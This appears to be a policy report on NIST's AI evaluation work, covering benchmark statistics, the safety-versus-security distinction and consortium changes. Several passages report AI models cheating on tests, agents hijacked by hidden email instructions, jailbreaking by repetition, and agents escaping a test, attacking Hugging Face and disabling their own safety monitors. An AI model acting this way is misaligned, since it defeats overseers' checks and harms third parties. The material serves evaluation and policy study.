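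This record is good evidence that a body that helps industry can also report industry's faults. It is weaker evidence that the centre would do so, because developers in the face recognition tests knew that NIST would publish their scores. Before each test, the centre could similarly agree with the developer what it will publish, whatever the result, and how long the developer will have to fix any dangerous flaw before publication. Supporters of adoption should want this too, because if hospitals suspect that a tester hides bad results, they cannot use its good ones to tell the $100,000 tool from the $20,000 one.

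## The case for measurement science without a policy goal in its name

For that hospital, accurate scores matter more than the tester's motives. Some people would base NIST's whole AI programme on this principle. They want NIST to make AI measurement valid and repeatable and to publish its methods, while Congress, regulators and buyers decide whether to use them for safety, security, fairness or sales. A laboratory can calibrate a thermometer without knowing whether the customer runs a clinic or a brewery.

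NIST has long described its own job in similar terms. Its page *SI measurement and evaluation* traces the work to the late 1960s, when the agency began testing automated fingerprint identification, and now calls all of it "SI" measurement. It reports hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems since then, typically of accuracy and robustness. The centre has had three names in three years, and a sound way to calculate a margin of error would have been equally useful under each.

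### An international network drops "safety"

On 21 November 2024, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The network's priorities were research, testing, shared ways to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

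A year later the American centre hosted the members in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. There they renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science to keep pace with the technology. This explains why members added "measurement" but not why they removed "safety". Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the change as one of a series. The timing supports this, since the British and American members had both dropped the word from their own names earlier that year. Australia, Canada and Singapore still call their own bodies AI safety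 institutes.

The network's members kept their separate goals. Britain's AI minister talked about trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said the American centre takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promised to advocate for American interests and, in the same sentence, for "gold-standard measurement science".

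They have still agreed on a fair amount. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement in February 2026. Evaluators should state what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report their uncertainty. They should also consider other languages and cultures, where a model's safeguards may work differently. One open question was whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. A safety institute would struggle without one, but a body that compares models on public benchmarks may not need one.

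In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can score. The members left out red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much AI helps a person do something, and "propensity" tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The guidance therefore does not cover tests for blackmail or jailbreaks. Agreement probably came more easily because the members began with the least disputed kind of test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

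### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

ARIA's pilot may not have measured bias well, which is a problem of construct validity. Suppose a company claims that its model reasons well because it solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) uses these problems to separate several questions that a sceptical buyer might ask:

- Do the scores agree with other tests of reasoning? (convergent validity)
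- Can the test tell reasoning apart from something else, such as a good memory? (discriminant validity)
- Do the scores predict later results that the buyer cares about? (predictive validity)
- Do they hold up in other settings? (external validity)

A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, which is a failure of discriminant validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. It warns that weak links between a task and the property it is meant to measure can misdirect research and leave policymakers without good evidence.

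Automated scoring adds another problem, according to the Network's guidance, because it pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. It is much easier to check whether a model picked option C than whether it explained a diagnosis in a way that a frightened patient could follow. The members therefore recommend comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

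A valid test can stop working if a model's training data included the questions, because a high score may then show only that the model memorized the answers. Testers call this contamination, and they usually guard against it by keeping the questions or answers private.

### What 62 per cent and 58 per cent show

Suppose model A answers 124 of 200 questions correctly (62 per cent) and model B answers 116 (58 per cent). An agency wants to know whether A is better at this kind of question.

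The usual calculation treats the 200 questions as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. Another sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much such scores typically vary. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right,

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

This gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points for A and 3.5 for B. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so it runs from 55.3 to 68.7 per cent for A and from 51.2 to 64.8 per cent for B.

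Those intervals overlap, but overlap alone does not show whether the models differ, so the agency should calculate the uncertainty of the gap itself. If the models had answered separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(3.4² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. The interval for the gap would run from −5.6 to 13.6 points, so B could easily be the better model.

Usually both models answer the same questions. This helps, because a hard question lowers both scores and has no effect on the gap. Only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong make a difference. If A alone is right on *b* questions and B alone on *c*,

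SE of the gap = √{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*}

| | A alone is right | B alone is right | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 18 | 10 | 2.6 points | −1.2 to 9.2 points |
| Case 2 | 8 | 0 | 1.4 points | 1.3 to 6.7 points |

The models score 62 and 58 per cent in both cases. In case 1 the agency can say that A did better on these questions and will probably do better on similar ones, but it has not shown that A is better. In case 2 it has fairly good evidence that A is better. These formulas are rough when the models disagree on so few questions, but an exact test leads to the same conclusions. Readers cannot tell from the two scores alone which case applies, which is a good reason to publish results question by question.

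By the same arithmetic, distinguishing a four-point gap from zero would take about 330 questions if the models kept disagreeing as often as in case 1. If each model answered a separate set of questions, each set would need about 1,150.

*NIST AI 800-3*, published in February 2026 and announced in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes two measures that many evaluators don't clearly separate. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider pool from which they were drawn. If the agency cares only about a fixed set of 200 questions, it can ignore the uncertainty from sampling them and account only for the model's inconsistency from one run to the next. NIST found that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy when their generalized accuracy does not differ significantly.

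NIST also tested the generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. Its simplest form gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *d*, and assumes that the chance *p* of a right answer follows log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *θ* − *d*. On data from 22 language models, the method often gave narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions.

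The method also revealed differences that average scores don't show. Models scored about 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid, but their answers to the same question varied more between attempts on the logic task. A company could learn which table questions not to give the model, but it might have to check every answer to the logic questions.

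### Models that cheat on tests

These calculations all assume that a model earned its score by doing the task. In late 2025 the centre searched its old test records for cases where this was untrue. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. They found two kinds, "solution contamination", in which the model gets the answer during the test, and "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

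| Benchmark | The task | What some models did | Share of records with successful cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Break into a practice system and find a secret string | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix an old bug in real software | Looked up the later, corrected code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix an old bug in real software | Switched off the failing check, or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
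| CVE-Bench (the centre's version) | Attack a server through one particular flaw | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o sent the server a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success. The shares CAISI reported are minimums, because it used language models to search the records and may have missed cases, although people confirmed every successful one. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI reported that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench's secret string on at least one task, and that no guess worked.

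A cheating rate of 4.8 per cent is larger than the gap between models A and B. If A cheated that often and B never did, the agency could buy the worse model.

The centre's figures are probably a poor guide to current systems, because the newest model in the records was GPT-5. NIST's *Background* describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, so the models could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. When the testing company Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15 per cent.

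The testers were partly at fault. The centre had never told models not to look up Cybench answers online. It had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only from other evaluators' records that they ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the changes that followed. Coding tests now run offline, cyber tests allow access only to approved sites, and the CVE-Bench instructions state that crashing the server some other way counts as a failure.

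No comparable fix exists for models that behave differently because they recognise a test. In its guidance, the Network asks evaluators to report any sign of this in a model's output, but acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without showing it.

### The methods NIST has published

NIST's recent guidance lets users choose the goal. In *NIST AI 800-2*, a draft on automated benchmarks, the centre advises evaluators to begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, according to ExecutiveGov. Benchmarks work best on structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. They work less well where people are involved or quality is a matter of opinion, as is the case with many of the harms that worry advocates of trustworthiness.

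NIST announced a broader method on 7 August 2026. The TEVV-Athlon draft shows organisations how to design an assessment of their own, made up of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on whatever they want to know. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages. A city that wants a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits might go through them like this:

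1. Articulate and organize: the city writes down its aims, such as fewer phone calls and no wrong answers about fines.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and plans the assessment. An afternoon in which residents try the chatbot could be one Event.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the assessment and collects the data.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: staff work out what the results support, what they failed to test and whether to go ahead.

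Marks, a risk consultant, approves of the framework's lack of a pass mark. He points to NIST's use of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. He still expects companies to feel pressure to turn the framework into a checklist. The flexibility also means that two cities may follow the framework faithfully and get results that nobody can compare, a drawback Marks does not dwell on.

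The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), by contrast, uses the same data and scoring for everyone. NIST launched it on 24 July to act as a "neutral 3rd party" (NIST, 2026). Organisations submit a task and an unpublished dataset, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models on the data without releasing it, which reduces the risk of contamination. As in the face recognition tests, developers know in advance that NIST will publish each model's name and score, with a measure of uncertainty.

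The first three tasks in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST described all three as image analysis. The programme opened with results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks. For now, the AITE is better evidence of how NIST would like to work than of what AI can do, though some general conclusions may be possible if NIST reaches the hundreds of tests it hopes to have eventually.

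"Zero drafts" are meant to bring methods like these into formal standards. Standards bodies can be slow, and many people affected by AI never take part in their work, so NIST accepts comments from anyone. It chose TEVV itself and the documentation of models and datasets as the pilot's two topics. The first full draft, on documentation, came out in July 2026, and ANSI reported that NIST would take comments until 16 September. The TEVV draft was still an outline at the end of July.

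NIST's *Outline* (2025) mostly clarifies vocabulary. Verification checks that a system meets its specifications, and validation checks that it suits its intended use, so a chatbot built to specification can pass verification but fail validation. NIST also wants to correct uses of "red teaming" that conflict with how other fields use the term, which was one of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaints. It decided against recommending particular test methods because the field is changing too fast. Once it submits the draft, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor, which fits the idea that others should make the final choices.

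### Where values enter

Critics of the neutral view hold that choosing what to measure is already a choice of values. Scholars who treat AI evaluation as a kind of social science have shown where the choice happens. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. Take harmful medical advice as an illustration:

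| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by "harmful advice" |
| Systematized concept | Advice that would probably injure a patient who followed it |
| Measurement instrument | 500 patients' questions and a guide for grading the answers |
| Measurements | The grade for each answer |

Another team might count advice as harmful if it frightens a patient out of seeing a doctor. That team would write different questions and might rank the models differently, even if both teams calculated their confidence intervals correctly. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third, which leaves their choice of values unrecorded.

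The Network's members largely concede this. They advise evaluators to decide a test's purpose first because it affects every later decision. They suggest using average accuracy to judge typical performance and worst-case figures to judge risk, so a model that is excellent on average but occasionally dangerous would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

The centre's work on cheating is an even better example, because the purpose determined what counted as the finding. NIST judged cheating by whether a model violated the tester's intent, and set aside whether the model knew it was breaking the rules. This is reasonable for someone who wants a valid score and can discard the bad runs. To a safety researcher, a model that knowingly breaks the rules may be the most important result, and NIST calls a model's willingness to do so "a separate and important issue".

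Defenders of the neutral view reply that people can share methods without sharing goals. The calculation for models A and B is the same whether the 200 questions concern nerve agents or tax returns. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives this reply some support, since its framework separates debates about concepts, which people with different perspectives can join, from debates about how to put a concept into practice. A fairness formula by Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the paper's co-authors, also leaves the choice between measures open.

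The response to NIST's drafts is also encouraging. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, welcomed the TEVV outline because it did not prescribe methods. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from civil rights and civil society groups, praised the benchmark guidance for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. These groups also wanted NIST to expand its guidance. Their agreement with TechNet may not last if a regulator makes one of NIST's methods compulsory.

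The reply works less well for deciding which tests to run, because money spent on quantum images is not available for testing medical advice. NIST plans to choose the AITE's early datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact they might have, but impact can only be judged against a goal. In a paper that UK AISI summarises, France's institute for AI evaluation advises testers with limited resources to ask first which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. A programme with no declared purpose would still have to answer those questions, and the answers would probably come from staff preferences, a minister's requests or whichever organisations offered data. NIST could at least make the answers visible by publishing, next to each score, who chose the concept and what the test leaves out.

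## Whether safety and security can be measured separately

A company gives an AI agent access to its email to answer customers, send invoices and book meetings. Someone who puts safety first would want to know how often the agent sends the wrong invoice, while someone who puts security first would want to know how often a stranger can get it to send him the customer list. Researchers have tried to define the boundary between the two concerns, and where they draw it affects which tests a small public programme pays for.

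### Accidents and adversaries

Most attempts to distinguish safety from security do so by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resilience against deliberate attack. This sense of "safety" is narrower than freedom from harm of any cause. They illustrate the distinction with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If noise has changed a letter, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But a forger who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Testing the checksum with random changes would show that it detects noise very well, but would not measure its resistance to forgery.

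Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, connect the distinction to two ways of measuring. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so a large sample gives a good estimate of how often they happen. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods. A fault that ordinary users would trigger once in a million times may work every time for someone who knows about it. If *L* is the harm that results, the two aims are roughly:

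- Safety: make the average of *L* over ordinary tasks as small as possible.
- Security: make the maximum of *L* over possible attacks as small as possible.

A safeguard can therefore fail a security test and still be worth having. A filter that a skilled attacker can get past may still prevent many accidents among people who aren't trying to get past it. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge a grey area, because some people provoke chatbots out of curiosity or for fun, as users of Microsoft's Tay did in 2016.

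### One per cent of tasks and one per cent of attacks

Suppose the email agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of ordinary tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, the company should expect 100 errors. If the errors are independent, the actual number will usually be between about 80 and 120, so the company can plan for them, for example by having someone check the largest invoices.

Now suppose that an email with a hidden instruction hijacks the agent 1 per cent of the time, and an attacker sends 200 of them. Each has a 99 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that they all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The chance of at least one success is

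1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attacker who needs only one copy of the customer list will therefore get it 87 per cent of the time. The chance rises to 98 per cent with 392 attempts, the number used in a jailbreaking study that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines.

An attacker without much skill can get past a model's safeguards by repeating a request. Chouldechova and colleagues set an old Llama 2 model to give unusually varied answers, then sent it 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, without disguising them. For 83 per cent of the requests, an automatic judge counted at least one answer as a success. Many of the requests were fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the result is better evidence that repetition works than that the model gave dangerous answers.

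The 87 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, so each has the same 1 per cent chance of success whatever happened on the others. An attacker will do better than this if he learns from his failures, and worse if the company blocks him after the tenth email. He may also have a trick that always works on one company in 100 and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 1 per cent, but sending it to the same company 200 times is no more likely to work than sending it once.

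In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain. The attack must therefore have had almost no chance in some cases, which cannot be seen from the average alone.

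The same formula applies to safety and security. At a 1 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 ordinary tasks is also 87 per cent. Most companies would accept that if the mistake were a wrong meeting time, but not if it were the loss of the customer list. A 1 per cent failure rate is less tolerable under attack because the attacker chooses which failure to aim for and can stop once he has it.

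Some accidents are as hard to tolerate as attacks. In July 2026, news reports collected in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) described a model that deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. The average number of errors is the wrong measure for a company with one irreplaceable database, even when nobody is attacking it.

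Testers can report both kinds of number. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, gives the share of attacks that succeed and estimates the chance that an agent gets a task right *k* times in a row. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials. For an agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 trials, the estimate for five in a row is 126/252, or 50 per cent.

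The two rates of 1 per cent also require different samples. A tester can estimate the rate of ordinary errors by drawing tasks at random from the company's real email. If the agent handles 300 of them without a mistake, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. No number of failed attacks gives the same assurance, because the next attacker may try something new. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model.

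That result sounds worse than it is. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, so even a model that failed on average once in 10,000 attempts would probably have failed at least once. The centre's other finding, that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, is more useful to a buyer.

Both kinds of test depend on a judge, human or automatic, that decides what counts as a failure. When failures are rare, even a slightly biased judge can report more false failures than real ones. If a judge catches every real hijacking but also flags 2 per cent of harmless runs, a true hijacking rate of 1 per cent will be measured as almost 3 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, yet the measured attack rates average 46 and 60 per cent because the judge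 makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

### Misuse and hijacking

Safeguards against misuse belong to both safety and security. Lin and colleagues place misuse where the two meet. The 2025 International AI Safety Report puts it under safety, while *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, puts it under security.

For a tester, the practical difference is whether the person gives up after a refusal. Developers train models to refuse plain requests for help with a crime, and a tester can measure this by making such requests. As Qi and colleagues point out, a determined criminal will keep trying after a refusal, so the tester also needs people who try to break the safeguard. A programme that tested only plain requests could report a high refusal rate for a model that any persistent person could misuse.

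Qi and colleagues also use this case to answer critics who thought jailbreaks unimportant because the bomb-making advice they produced was too crude to work. The critics had a point about the safety of the models of the time, but on a security view the safeguard had still failed, and that would matter more as models became more capable. Models can now find and exploit software flaws by themselves, which favors the security view.

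Agent hijacking is a security breach that harms other people, such as the customers whose details the email agent gives away. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that whether a rule such as "never send a file outside the company without asking" is about safety or security depends on the source of the risk, not on the rule's wording. A tester can use the same software to check whether the agent follows the rule both on an ordinary day and when an email contains a hidden instruction.

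The tester should report those results separately, because a change that improves one can hurt the other. Training a model on attacks can make it more resistant but less accurate in normal use, according to Qi and colleagues. Suppose a new filter cuts the success rate of hijacking emails from 1 to 0.5 per cent but raises the share of ordinary tasks the agent mishandles from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The chance of at least one success in 200 attacks falls from 87 to 63 per cent, while the expected number of errors in 10,000 tasks rises from 100 to 150. Whether the filter is an improvement depends on how much the company worries about each kind of failure.

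### An agent as an insider

An AI agent with access to email and files may do harm even if no outsider has tampered with it, just as an employee with a key can steal from the company without breaking in.

The centre treated a risk that involves no adversary as a security problem in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026). Besides attacks on models and hidden backdoors, the notice covered the risk that "uncompromised models" would threaten the systems around them, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives. Yet it excluded comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks, which most readers would call a security problem. The notice cited a statute that covers both the safety of AI systems and their robustness to attack.

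Groups with different interests also use "security" broadly. In its response to NIST, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, connected AI security with "broader societal resilience". It expected that addressing "deeper security and trustworthiness issues" would make people and businesses more willing to adopt agents. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, lists "misbehaviors" alongside poisoning and hijacking as challenges to agent security. It attributes them to developers' lack of technical methods to guarantee reliable behaviour, which is close to how safety advocates describe the problem.

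In OpenAI's most serious case, its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after getting out of an internal test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a warning that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", and concludes that preventing more such incidents will take work on alignment and control as well as security. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had listed 19 incidents by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

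OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) adds that Meta disclosed a similar break-in during one of its own tests and blamed a misconfiguration. The misconfiguration explains how Meta's model could reach an outside system but not why it attacked one.

OpenAI's account also shows the risk of treating such an event only as a security problem, since fixing a weakness does not explain why the agents were looking for one. On 5 July, after its agents had caused an outage, the company opened a security incident. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing. One internal team had noticed worrying behaviour in late May, but the people leading the response did not know how significant it was. Within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, though the connection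 is easier to see in hindsight.

That search makes an insider hard to measure as an accident, because a faulty brake does not search for other ways to fail. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, so the repeated-attempts calculation applies to them although there was no attacker. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of getting past its limits on each try, it has an 87 per cent chance of getting past them at least once in 200 independent tries. Assuming independence is optimistic here, because OpenAI's agents shared what they discovered.

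These cases are hard to sort by intent. In October OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened the systems monitoring them. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, the company could not yet say whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* puts current cases of misalignment in a grey area between unintentional harm and lasting harmful goals. With the set-up in the centre's October practices, a tester can count how often an agent breaks its operator's limits without first determining why.

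How people categorize an incident can also determine who hears about it. In September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant wiki for German software developers. An EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The episode fits none of those categories cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, but it could still have been a useful early warning.

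### Theft, discrimination and over-reliance

Other cases clearly belong to either safety or security. Stealing the weights of the email agent's model does not change the agent's accuracy. Lin and colleagues class model theft as a security problem, and testing for it means attacking the developer's servers and staff accounts, which has little in common with questioning a model. The thief may later remove the model's safeguards and hurt people, but a tester can establish that the developer's security failed without measuring that harm.

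Discriminatory errors usually occur without an attacker. The email agent might, for example, give less helpful answers to customers who write in imperfect English. A red-teamer could find one bad answer, but that would not show whether one group gets them more often. To show that, a tester needs many pairs of emails with the same complaint, one in fluent English and one in imperfect English. Lin and colleagues note that an adversary could exploit a predictable bias to target disinformation, but stopping that adversary would not improve the answers these customers get.

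Over-reliance depends on the user as well as the model. Qi and colleagues give the example of lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Suppose the email agent writes 10,000 drafts with errors in 100 of them, and an employee who reads each one carefully catches 90, so ten reach customers. After a few good months she starts to skim and catches only 50, so 50 reach customers, although the model is no worse. A benchmark would show no change, so a tester has to watch people use the system for long enough to become careless.

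### Words and money

Much of the disagreement about hijacking and insiders is about words. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) includes the integrity of an agent's goals, human oversight and physical safety among the properties that security should protect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses Lin and colleagues' definitions but groups its material by remedy, with security and privacy together because both rely on controls such as encryption and restricted access. A laboratory could run the same hijacking test under either scheme and get the same result.

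The terms "safety" and "security" can still cause problems when a funder or a government reads them literally. Qi and colleagues describe a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded that kind of work under a different programme. The Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Diplomats face a further difficulty because Chinese and Russian each have a single word that covers both safety and security.

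These examples support naming both aims in a mandate, as the statute behind the centre's January notice does, but they do not show that one set of tests can serve both. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) sorted 61 papers on agent safety, broadly defined, and found 23 on functional safety, 29 on attacks and only 9 that contributed to both. It warns that "coverage in one is not coverage in the other", because the methods differ.

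The choice between safety and security therefore matters most for tests that only one side needs. A security programme would spend additional money on protecting weights or on skilled people who invent new attacks. A safety programme would spend it on random samples of ordinary work or on studies of over-reliance, and advocates of trustworthiness would add tests for discrimination. Both security and safety programmes have good reason to fund tests of hijacking, misuse and agents that break their limits unprompted, so a centre with $10 million could start there without deciding whether to call them safety or security tests. It would still have to decide which of the other tests to fund, because even the best red team would not detect over-reliance, such as the employee no longer reading the drafts.

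## What each change of name did to the work plan and the budget

Comparing NIST's plans and budgets before and after each name change can show whether a name affects which tests the agency pays for. Some wording changed a great deal, but NIST made the most pointed edits while the centre and its consortium still had "safety" in their names. The centre's duties hardly changed when it took its latest name. Congress has kept the centre's regular funding at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024.

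### What the consortium dropped, kept and added

NIST has described the consortium's work in more detail than the centre's. NIST's 2023 notice announcing the group, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, gave it nine tasks and listed 17 kinds of expertise that members could offer. The current list, on a page NIST updated on 20 October 2026, has 11.

| | Kinds of expertise |
|---|---|
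| Dropped since 2023 | AI safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; AI fairness; red-teaming; human-AI teaming and interaction; socio-technical methods |
| Kept | Data and documentation; metrology; governance; system design and development; deployment; TEVV; explainability and interpretability; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |

Socio-technical methods study an AI system together with the people and organisations that use it. Most of the expertise NIST dropped is what advocates of safety or trustworthiness would look for first, while the one addition suits people who prioritise security.

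NIST edited the consortium's purpose in the same way. In 2023 it wanted methods that would "promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In the May 2026 notice announcing the new name, NIST (2026) wanted methods to "promote the development and use of AI". The October page mentions only "the development of super intelligence". It also omits the 2023 promise that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

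Some of these edits came long before any change of name. In March 2025 NIST sent members a revised agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the expected skills. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* and Genevieve Smith (2025), in Tech Policy Press, both reported the removal. In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged members to look for discriminatory behaviour in models, for example by race, gender or age. In the new one, it told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

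The centre was called the AI Safety Institute for another three months, and the consortium kept "safety" in its name for another 14 months, so the new names cannot have caused the edits. Trump's executive order of January 2025, which uses similar language about ideological bias, is a more likely cause.

In May 2026 NIST replaced the nine tasks with six task groups. It also named a number of "focus areas", subjects around which it plans to organise activities. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists them. Matching the old tasks to the new plan takes some judgement, but the result looks roughly like this:

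| Task in November 2023 | Closest match in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for developing and deploying AI in safe, secure and trustworthy ways | Task groups on TEVV and on documentation |
| Benchmarks for AI capabilities, especially harmful ones | Task groups on evaluation methods and on chemical and biological security |
| Secure development of generative AI | Cybersecurity, as a focus area |
| Testing environments | None by name |
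| Red-teaming and privacy-preserving machine learning | Privacy engineering, as a focus area; a task group that covers leaks and attacks |
| Authenticating digital content | The same subject, as a focus area |
| Workforce skills | The same subject, as a kind of expertise |
| How people understand and use AI | A task group that supports ARIA |
| How the organisations that build and use AI depend on one another | None by name |

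The new plan adds energy, agriculture, law enforcement and high-security data centres to the focus areas. NIST also wants the consortium to promote the use of American AI, which was not one of its tasks in 2023. The task group that serves intelligence analysts is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL). NIST wants it to work on misinformation, faulty reasoning, leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to attack. NIST does not mention discrimination, although the group's name includes the word "bias".

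Work on chemical and biological risks is the best evidence that a label can change while the subject stays the same. In October 2024, when NIST still had a Safety Institute, it published *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for public advice on AI models that speed up research in chemistry and biology but could be misused. The task group that NIST is now restarting has "security" in its title and will share methods for measuring much the same risks.

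ARIA, which tested everyday applications such as a meal planner, also continued, with a task group to support it. Red-teaming continued even after it disappeared from the consortium's list of expertise. By March 2026 the centre had built an automated system that searches for attacks on AI agents, according to NIST's slides for its advisory committee. A member could presumably still offer red-teaming under "security vulnerabilities".

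An equivalent for fairness is harder to find. An organisation that tests hiring software for discrimination could describe its work as TEVV, but the new plan contains no request for that kind of test.

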